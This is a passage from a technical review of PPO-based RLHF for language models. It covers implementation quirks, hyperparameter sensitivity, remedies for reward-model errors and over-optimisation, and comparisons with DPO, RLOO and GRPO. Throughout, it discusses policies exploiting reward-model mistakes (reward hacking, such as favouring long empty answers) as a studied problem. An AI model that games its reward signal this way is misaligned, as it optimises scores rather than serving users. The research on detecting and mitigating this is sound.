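The sampling temperature can cause a similar mismatch. The program divides the network's outputs by this number before converting them to probabilities. In an informal test for their 2023 blog post, Huang and colleagues left out this division when computing the log probabilities. The KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

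They found the most surprising difference in the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by an estimate of its usual size plus a small constant. The constant prevents tiny gradients from causing large steps. OpenAI wrote its 2019 code in TensorFlow, but most developers now use PyTorch, which applies the constant slightly differently. With the same nominal value and Adam's usual settings, the constant is effectively about 30 times smaller in PyTorch at the first step, and the difference fades as training continues.

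| After two epochs of training | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 |
| Share of token ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 |

The smallest GPT-2 model performed about the same with either version. With GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 nats in one run, almost three times the target. Two developers could therefore copy every setting in a published table and still get different early updates.

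### How sensitive is PPO overall?

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, ran one of the few explicit searches of PPO settings. They tested each of four learning rates, from $7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, with each of four penalties for a missing end marker, from 5 to 40 points. The rewards came from a language model acting as judge, not from a trained reward model. The best of the 16 combinations had a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and a penalty of 10. They concluded that PPO was significantly sensitive to its settings, partly because it needed the end-marker penalty to produce valid responses.

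They ran this search on a helpfulness dataset, then also applied PPO to summarisation and harmlessness. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each policy's responses to the reference responses, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.9% ± 1.8 | 88.3% ± 0.3 |
| Summarisation | 65.9% ± 5.2 | 80.2% ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness | 82.2% ± 0.5 | 84.6% ± 1.1 |

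PPO did worse than RLOO, which has no value model, even on the task used for tuning. But the value model in these runs was only an extra output layer on the policy. He et al. suggest a separate network might have helped. They were also proposing a competitor to PPO, so they had less reason to keep tuning PPO.

*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) also describes PPO as highly sensitive. Its first experiments searched widely for a good configuration on mathematics and medical questions, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All the remaining experiments used the best configuration from that search, which assumes that it carries over to other models. The 2025 survey's rating of PPO is a judgement based on the literature, not a measurement.

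The main evidence that success is not highly sensitive to settings comes from Huang and colleagues (2024). They used a single learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, at three model sizes, without searching for a better one. GPT-3.5 rated summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy above the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. However, they took most of their other settings from Stiennon and colleagues, who had searched separately at each stage. Their success therefore shows that the learning rate does not need precise tuning once the other settings are good, but it does not show that a developer could choose every setting carelessly.

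The same settings failed in two of four runs at 1 billion parameters, where the reward model was much less accurate, so a configuration that works with one reward model can fail with another.

Published PPO configurations differ a good deal in other respects:

| Source | $\beta$ | Policy learning rate | Responses per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.05 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 512 |
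| Zheng and colleagues | 0.05 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 128 |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.05 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 512 |
| He and colleagues | 0.05 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 512 |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | 0.001 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 256 |

The learning rates span a factor of six. Zheng and colleagues trained stably with batches of 128, a size that Lin and colleagues found unstable. Zheng's lower learning rate may have compensated for the noisier gradients of a small batch, so a limit found for one setting may not hold when other settings differ.

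Measuring sensitivity properly would also require several runs of each configuration, because the random seed alone can change the result. In He and colleagues' summarisation runs, PPO's win rate varied by 5.2 points across seeds. If that figure is a standard deviation, two runs with identical settings would often differ by 7 points or more. A researcher who ran each configuration only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the settings.

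## Which remedies work, and how well?

The KL penalty and fixes to the value model can stabilize a run, but they don't correct the reward model's mistakes. Other remedies are meant to reduce those mistakes or weaken their effect on the policy. Some are applied before policy training, some change how each update uses the scores, and some change the reward model during the run. Most of the tests below used small models and algorithms without a value model, so they are only indirect evidence about PPO.

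### Correcting the labels

CleanRM, the method of Pan and colleagues, corrects annotation errors while the reward model trains. It needs a small set of labels that experts have checked, which made up 5% of the training data in their experiments. A small network estimates two probabilities for each response $x$: $\mu(x)$, that an annotator marks a good response as bad, and $\nu(x)$, that an annotator marks a bad response as good. It learns them by making the corrected labels resemble the checked labels of similar responses. A label $r$ of 1 (good) or 0 (bad) then counts as

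$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}.$$

With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a label of "good" counts as 1.29 and a label of "bad" as −0.14. Annotators mark a truly good response as good 80% of the time, so its corrected label averages 1. For a truly bad response, the average is 0. The correction therefore removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are right.

Pan and colleagues trained reward models on a safety dataset with simulated label errors, then used GRPO to train two 8-billion-parameter policies. The table shows safety scores on three benchmarks, where higher is safer. SelectiveRM is an earlier correction method that uses no checked labels.

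| Policy | Benchmark | Ordinary reward model | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.794 |
| | FFT | 0.287 | 0.432 | 0.515 |
| | DAN | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.648 | 0.696 |
| | FFT | 0.399 | 0.544 | 0.582 |
| | DAN | 0.463 | 0.531 | 0.575 |

SelectiveRM achieved between 43% and 79% of CleanRM's gain, so checked labels are not needed for much of the benefit. The comparison does not include a policy trained with error-free labels, so it does not show how much of the damage remained. Safety scores also cannot show whether a policy became safer by refusing harmless requests.

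The simulated errors probably suited the method, because Pan and colleagues set the error rates from another reward model's predictions, so the errors followed patterns that a similar network could learn. Real annotators may make less predictable mistakes. The method uses labels on single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave extending it to comparisons for future work.

### Using several reward models

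Separately trained reward models make partly different errors, and averaging their scores cancels some of the difference. If each of $M$ models has an error with variance $v$ on a response, and the errors of any two models have correlation $c$, the average score has an error variance of

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right).$$

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and even infinitely many models would leave half of it.

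*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) studies more cautious ways to combine the scores of several reward models. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models, such as $\lambda$ times the variance.

Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2. The second response has the higher average (1.4 against 1.1) but a much lower worst score (0.2 against 1.0). The variances are 0.01 and 2.08, so the uncertainty-weighted score favours the second response only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.14.

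Ono and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation in the experimental set-up of Gao and colleagues. The main limit, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues identified in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), is that policies still exploit a misleading feature when all the reward models overrate it. If every model scores long answers one point too high, the average and the lowest score are also one point too high, and the spread between the scores does not reveal the error.

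Later tests of uncertainty weighting have been less favourable. Ono and colleagues combined it with Dr. GRPO, using three reward models, each smaller than the single model it was compared with. It lowered the final win rate in all four summarisation settings, including from 66.9% to 59.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. In two tests on general instructions, it raised the win rate from 26.9% to 38.3% and from 42.3% to 46.9%. The ensemble's worst win rate was 6.1%, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Three full-size reward models reached only 5.9% with the same policy, so the small size of the reward models does not explain that result.

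Banerjee and colleagues tested the penalty with PPO and found almost no difference from plain PPO. But their version subtracted the penalty from a single reward model's score, not from the average, so it left out any benefit of averaging.

### Taking bigger steps where the scores are reliable

Banerjee and colleagues propose a different use for the same disagreement. They define risk as the probability that the trained policy's average true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. The probability is over possible reward models, since training the reward model again could have produced different scores.

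Their example has three possible responses, each with a starting probability of one third. The worst response has the least certain score, so it can easily appear to be the best. They drew 1,000 sets of scores and updated the policy on each. The policy ended up worse than it started in 39% of cases when the update ignored variance, and in 0.15% when the update took it into account.

The following invented values give similar risks. Let the true rewards $r_i$ be 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and let the scores have standard deviations $\sigma_i$ of 3.5, 0.12 and 0.12. An ordinary small update changes each probability in proportion to the score minus the average score. With $d_i$ as the true reward minus the average true reward, its risk is

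$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 d_i^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.29) \approx 39\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The risk-aware update instead changes each probability in proportion to

$$\frac{R_i - m}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad m = \frac{\sum_j R_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},$$

where $R_i$ is the score. This almost ignores the first response and compares the other two, whose scores differ by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.17. The risk falls to $\Phi(-2.95)$, or about 0.16%.

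The risk-aware update lowers the risk, but it leaves the worst response almost as likely as before, because that response's score contains too little information to act on. Risk here means how often a policy gets worse, regardless of how much it gains or loses.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting minimises risk among updates that limit a quadratic measure of distance from the reference policy. The proof assumes that the reward models' scores follow a normal distribution centred on the true reward. This allows errors to be correlated between responses but excludes any bias that all the models share. Such a bias could do more harm than usual under this weighting, because a response that every model overrates equally has a low variance and so gets a large weight.

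The proof also requires steps too small to reduce any response's probability to zero. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that language models can't meet this requirement, because the probability of a full response is extremely small. Their practical method, risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), is an approximation that runs ordinary PPO, with its KL penalty, on the reweighted scores. PPO samples only one response per prompt here, so they use one $m$ for the whole batch instead of one per prompt.

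They tested RAPO with PPO on two policies. The reward models were 20 output layers on one shared network, with an average accuracy of only 58.6% on held-out human comparisons. Each run used one of them as the reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. The table shows the measured risk at the last checkpoint within each KL limit.

| Policy | Method | 0.5 nats | 1 nat | 2 nats | 4 nats | 8 nats |
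|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | PPO | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| | PPO with variance penalty | 15.7% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| | RAPO | 14.8% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | PPO | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| | PPO with variance penalty | 26.7% | 33.8% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
| | RAPO | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

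Banerjee and colleagues put the resolution of the Pythia figures at about 6 percentage points, and only the difference at 8 nats is clearly larger than that. The Qwen results are much stronger, but their precision is unclear because the paper reports about 20 samples in one place and 60 to 69 in another.

RAPO's risk on Qwen rose to between 14.2% and 21.5% with five reward models, still far below plain PPO's. The risk also rose for plain PPO, which does not use the variance estimate, from 27.7% to 48.2% at the tightest limit. Something other than ensemble size must have differed between these runs, so they do not isolate its effect.

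The evidence is clearer in simulations where the true reward is known. Risk was 3.4% with the ordinary update and 2.3% with the risk-aware update using five reward models. With only three reward models, the variance estimate was poor, and the risk-aware update did worse than the ordinary one, with a risk of 5.2%. The risk-aware update also had no advantage when all the scores were equally uncertain.

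These simulations also suggest why subtracting a penalty works less well. With 50 possible responses, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 increased the risk from 16.9% to 29.1%. A large penalty pushes the policy away from uncertain responses even when they are good, whereas dividing by the variance leaves their probabilities nearly unchanged.

### Reducing the weight of fragile advantages

Ono and colleagues need only one reward model. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses the radius $\Delta_j$ described earlier, which measures how much the reward model's last layer must change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. It multiplies each advantage by

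$$1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}.$$

For example, two responses might both have an advantage of 0.375 but have radii of 0.375 and 0.075. If $\epsilon = 0.15$, their weights are 0.6 and −1, so their new advantages are 0.225 and −0.375. The update still reinforces the first response, though less strongly, but makes the second less likely. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of each batch, between 10% and 50%, gets a negative weight, which reverses the most fragile updates.

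They compared it with Dr. GRPO and two other remedies. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the comparison data, and AdvPO uses pessimistic rewards based on uncertainty estimated from that data. The table shows how often a larger model preferred each policy's final responses to the reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
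| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

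SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training had over-optimised. With Dr. GRPO, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy peaked at a win rate of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0%. Stopping at that peak would therefore have achieved most of the improvement, but it requires knowing the true reward during the run. SignCert-PO made little difference where Dr. GRPO already worked well. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, it raised the win rate from 87.3% to 89.0% in a single run.

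A simpler method that weights responses only by the size of their advantage reached 54.3% in the Pythia test. Most of the gain over Dr. GRPO therefore came from downweighting or reversing small advantages, and less came from the features that make a response unusual for its group.

SignCert-PO takes almost no extra time, but it still needs a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.001$, quality collapsed both with and without the method. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, using the same judge that stood in for the true reward. A developer without that judge would have to choose the settings some other way. Ono and colleagues also derive an approximate version of SignCert-PO for PPO, but their experiments use Dr. GRPO.

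A large, confident error can have a large radius and so keep nearly its full weight.

### Dividing out known error rates

For rewards of 1 or 0, El Mansouri and colleagues apply the same correction as CleanRM, but to the rewards during policy training. They first measure the reward model's false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$ on examples with known answers, and then replace each reward $r$ with

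$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

This remedy cancels the shrinkage of the expected gradient. It was tested using Dr. GRPO, with two reward models on grade-school mathematics and one on programming.

| Policy | Reward model | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| | AceMath-7B, mathematics | 70.9% | 73.2% |
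| | RM-Mistral-7B, code | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| | AceMath-7B, mathematics | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| | RM-Mistral-7B, code | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gain was 6.7 percentage points, but it is unclear whether removing errors caused it. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the $\rho^+$ in the correction's numerator. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction then only multiplies every advantage by the same number, about 1.7 for AceMath. This does not change which responses an update favours, and it has the same effect on the optimal policy as lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to about 0.006.

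A result with simulated errors supports this doubt. The Llama policy reached 65.7% with correct rewards, 59.8% with error rates of 10% and 20%, and 71.0% after the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Alternatively, larger advantages may have helped by themselves. A run with correct but equally enlarged rewards could test this.

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so multiplying the rewards by a positive constant has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what that standard deviation would be if the rewards had no errors.

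| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, standard GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B reward model | AceMath-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| Corrected rewards only | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Corrected rewards and standard deviation | 79.1% | 75.2% |

Training should be nearly identical in the first two rows, because the division cancels the correction. Yet the results differ by 3.7 points with one reward model and 0.8 with the other. Variation between runs can apparently be as large as the gains from the full correction, which were 2.7 and 2.8 points.

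The method also needs examples with known answers. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data, about 1,500 problems, and measured the error rates once, but these rates can change as the policy learns. The correction also gives the same credit to all accepted responses, including those that exploit the reward model.

### Capping and reshaping rewards

Capping rewards limits how much the policy can gain from any error. If all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the optimal policy raises no response's probability by more than a factor of $\exp(B/\beta)$, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $B/\beta$. This holds however extreme the original scores were, which rules out the failure of the KL penalty under heavy-tailed errors. But the limit can be loose, such as 20 nats when $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

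A smooth curve can have a similar effect. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Fu and colleagues that recommends rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off, such as a sigmoid. Under the standard sigmoid, raising a centred score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds only 0.02. The policy then gains little from pursuing extreme scores, but also little from real improvements to responses that already score well.

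Wang, Lin and colleagues also derive the best capped reward for the case where the scores are correct. It gives $B$ to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it, with a separate threshold for each prompt. This reward can overcome a strong preference in the reference policy. In a simpler example, the reference policy writes a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, with true rewards of 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes the neutral answer 23% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, this rises to 69%.

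But if the reward model is inaccurate, a small error near the threshold can change a response's reward by the full $B$. The method was tested only by steering a fixed model as it generated text, so the results do not show how the method would behave over a long PPO run.

### Updating the reward model during the run

All the policy-training methods above can still work less well when the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the comparison data. Retraining the reward model addresses this problem more directly. Ono and colleagues tried the method of Ackermann and colleagues, retraining the reward model on reweighted old comparisons after every 100,000 samples.

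| Pythia, 1 billion, summaries | Fixed reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 57.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Retraining helped Dr. GRPO about as much as SignCert-PO did. Using both added only 2.3 points, and the retrained results come from one seed, so the combination may not be better than SignCert-PO alone.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues train the reward model on the policy's new responses, without new human labels. They add an output that predicts the average score the reward model gives the current policy's responses to each prompt. Responses that score above this average count as good examples and those below it as bad ones, and each update pushes the scores of the two groups further apart. Early in training, the method leaves out responses close to the average, then gradually admits them.

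With the improved reward model, a policy's length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.7% to 54.2%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0 rose from 30.2% to 33.9%. Wang and colleagues tested the method with GRPO, RLOO and GSPO, none of which uses a value model.

Because the labels come from the reward model's own scores, this method can reinforce the model's mistakes. Suppose the average score for a prompt is 2.0, a long, empty answer scores 3.5, and a short, useful one scores 1.5. The method labels the long answer good and the short one bad, and the update widens the gap between their scores. The gains may come partly from larger score differences, which can speed up training even if the ranking is no more accurate.

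### What each remedy needs and misses

| Remedy | What it needs | Policy training in the tests above | Errors it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanRM | Some checked labels | GRPO | Errors on new kinds of response |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | Several reward models | PPO and Dr. GRPO | Errors that all the models share |
| RAPO | Preferably five or more reward models | PPO | Errors that all the models share |
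| SignCert-PO | Access to the reward model's last layer | Dr. GRPO | Large, confident errors |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | Examples with known answers | GRPO and Dr. GRPO | Errors the policy can learn to exploit |
| Capped rewards | A suitable cap or curve | None | Wrong rankings within the cap |
| Retraining on old comparisons | The original comparisons | Dr. GRPO | Annotators' shared biases |
| Retraining on the reward model's own labels | Extra reward-model training | GRPO, RLOO and GSPO | Errors already in its scores |

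RAPO has the most direct evidence for PPO, but its largest gain comes from a single 7-billion-parameter policy and weak reward models. SignCert-PO takes less compute and has been tested more broadly, though not with PPO. If a reward model is already fairly accurate on the policy's responses, the results of Ono and colleagues suggest that either method may add little.

A bias that annotators share is harder to fix. If they all favour long answers, separately trained reward models will probably favour them too, the signs of the advantages will often be hard to flip, and retraining on the same comparisons will teach the same preference. Detecting the bias requires information beyond the original comparisons, such as checked labels, known answers or new human judgements of the policy's latest responses.

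## Does removing the reward model or PPO remove the instability?

Developers can remove parts of the PPO pipeline instead of repairing it. The table shows three common ways to do this and the errors that remain.

| Simplification | What it removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Separate reward model, value model, sampling during training | Errors in the comparisons, and wrong guesses about responses that nobody compared |
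| RLOO and GRPO | Value model | Reward errors that differ between responses to the same prompt |
| Verifiable rewards | Learned reward model | Wrong reference answers and faulty checkers |

### Training directly on comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, called RLHF "complex and often unstable" and proposed training the policy directly on human comparisons. Their derivation rearranges the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which makes the reward equal to $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant is hard to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting the trained policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ then gives every response a score, known as the implicit reward:

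$$r_\pi = \beta\,\big(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

DPO uses this score in the reward model's loss, which turns it into a loss for the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y_w) - r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

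DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. With 7 billion parameters each, these take about 126 gigabytes of memory, half as much as the four networks PPO uses. DPO also has far fewer settings. Huang and colleagues list five for the DPO models they trained on Reddit summaries, compared with 14 for PPO, which also needs a reward model with settings of its own.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. DPO has no value model whose errors could distort policy updates, and no sampling loop that can collapse. But it trains on the same comparisons as a reward model would, so it also learns from wrong labels and from preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent.

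### Responses that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible responses. The reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. If the policy writes A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right).$$

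The DPO loss is lowest when $b = 0$, however small $a$ is. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the lowest possible loss, although no data support C. PPO's objective rules this policy out because the KL penalty is infinite for a policy that writes a response the reference policy never writes. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, every policy that is optimal for PPO with a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for PPO.

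The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model never assigns. Suppose the reference policy wrote C once in 10,000 responses. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty for moving 90% of the probability to C would be only 0.40 points of reward, so a reward model that overrated C by more than that could lead PPO to C as well. PPO still has a practical advantage because it samples from the current policy. If the policy starts to write C, the reward model scores those responses and the KL penalty applies to them, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset.

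Disagreement between annotators leaves the same gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* considers a dataset in which one annotator preferred response A to response B and another preferred B to A. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely then minimises the loss, including policies that almost always produce a third response, C.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

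To test whether this matters in practice, the same work trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ each. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, as they do with a learned reward model. With weak KL constraints, most runs had their highest win rate after only a quarter of one pass over the data.

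Over-optimisation was worst in the 1-billion-parameter models and mild in the largest. IPO was less affected than DPO, and its 6.9-billion-parameter policies showed little or no decline. IPO trains towards a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

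Developers could not have spotted the decline from the training statistics, because within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. DPO therefore removes PPO's misleading reward curve but does not provide a better warning sign.

The implicit reward also predicts preferences less accurately than a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues trained both on the same comparisons in the same order, and the implicit reward had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suspect the implicit reward is harder to train. At $\beta = 0.05$, a score gap of 1 requires the log ratios of the two responses to differ by 20 nats. For two 30-token summaries, this could mean making every token of the chosen one about 40% more likely and every token of the rejected one about 28% less likely. With a reward model, adjusting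 the last layer can produce the same gap.

### Comparisons of DPO with PPO

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which collects new responses from the policy in each round and labels them with a reward model or, for programs, with test cases. The table's dialogue and safety results are for 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and its programming results are for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model.

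| Test | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Share of responses rated safe | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

When GPT-4 compared the dialogue responses, it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%. On the safety dataset, iterative DPO matched PPO's safety but was much less helpful. On the programming tasks, DPO's policy ended up writing meaningless code. However, PPO's reward on those tasks came from running the programs, so the programming results do not show how well PPO does with a learned reward model.

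DPO was also sensitive to its data. Starting from a model that had never trained on the safety dataset, it reached a safety rate of only 55.4%. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%.

PPO's advantage in these tests depended on careful tuning. The table shows PPO's accuracy on the introductory APPS problems as Xu and colleagues added three features.

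| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one | 44.4% |

A developer who stopped at the first version of PPO would have halved the model's accuracy and concluded that PPO was the worse method.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a smaller advantage for PPO with 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 models. It trained models with each method on the same comparisons from five datasets, and PPO had the higher average every time, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. PPO did better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

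He and colleagues got the opposite result in two of their three tasks. The table shows win rates against reference responses, averaged over three seeds. Online DPO uses an AI judge to compare new responses from the policy throughout training.

| Task | DPO on fixed comparisons | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 67.2% ± 1.9 | 78.5% ± 1.5 | 65.9% ± 5.2 |
| Helpfulness | 81.3% ± 0.9 | 89.8% ± 0.6 | 72.9% ± 1.8 |
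| Harmlessness | 77.9% ± 0.9 | 83.6% ± 0.7 | 82.2% ± 0.5 |

PPO's results also varied more between seeds than DPO's on summarisation and helpfulness. The value model shared a network with the policy in these runs, which may have hurt PPO's performance.

Together, these studies support the 2023 complaint that PPO is hard to get right. But well-tuned PPO usually did better than DPO, which failed badly on code, so the studies do not support the stronger claim that DPO gives equally good results without the difficulty.

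### Why two stages can do better

It is not obvious why a separate reward model should help, because it learns only from the comparisons and so cannot contain more information about human preferences than they do. Sampling from the policy adds no such information either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with perfect optimisation, training through a reward model and training directly on the comparisons lead to the same policy. The proof also assumes that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of reward functions.

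Their explanation for the gap in practice is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. A simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary, while the policy that writes good summaries is much more complicated, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the rule but not the policy. Reinforcement learning uses the rule to narrow the search to policies that score well under it, whereas DPO has to find the policy from the comparisons alone.

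Swamy and colleagues tested this account on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using DPO's loss in both routes so that a different optimiser could not explain the results. They found evidence that none of better regularisation, sampling from the policy or wider reward-model data is a sufficient explanation alone, though they could not rule out that each plays some part. Huang and colleagues' experiments fit Swamy and colleagues' account, because DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model trained on the same data.

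This argument is about the quality of the final policy, not the stability of training. If a reward model learns simple rules most easily, it may also learn simple wrong ones, such as preferring longer responses. The search would then favour policies that score well under the wrong rule.

Iterative and online DPO use part of the two-stage route, because a reward model or another judge labels the policy's new responses. This keeps the comparisons closer to what the policy currently writes, but the judge's errors again become part of the training target.

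### Removing the value model

RLOO and GRPO keep the reward but replace the value model with a group baseline. For each prompt, the policy writes $K$ responses. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each response's reward with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

RLOO's baseline for a response does not depend on that response, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Subtracting the mean of all $K$ rewards instead, as Dr. GRPO does, gives the same advantages multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and uses PPO's clip. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLOO and GRPO as closely related, differing mainly in clipping and in how they apply the KL penalty.

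*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of PPO's components address a problem that language models rarely have. Researchers designed PPO for policies that start from random weights, where gradient estimates vary a lot and one large update can ruin a run. A fine-tuned language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates should vary less.

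Their experiments used Llama and Pythia models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

- Simple policy-gradient training beat PPO's win rate by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.
- Within PPO, the reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where errors in the value model do not bias the gradient, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.
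- Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, and the clip affected less than 5% of each batch on average.

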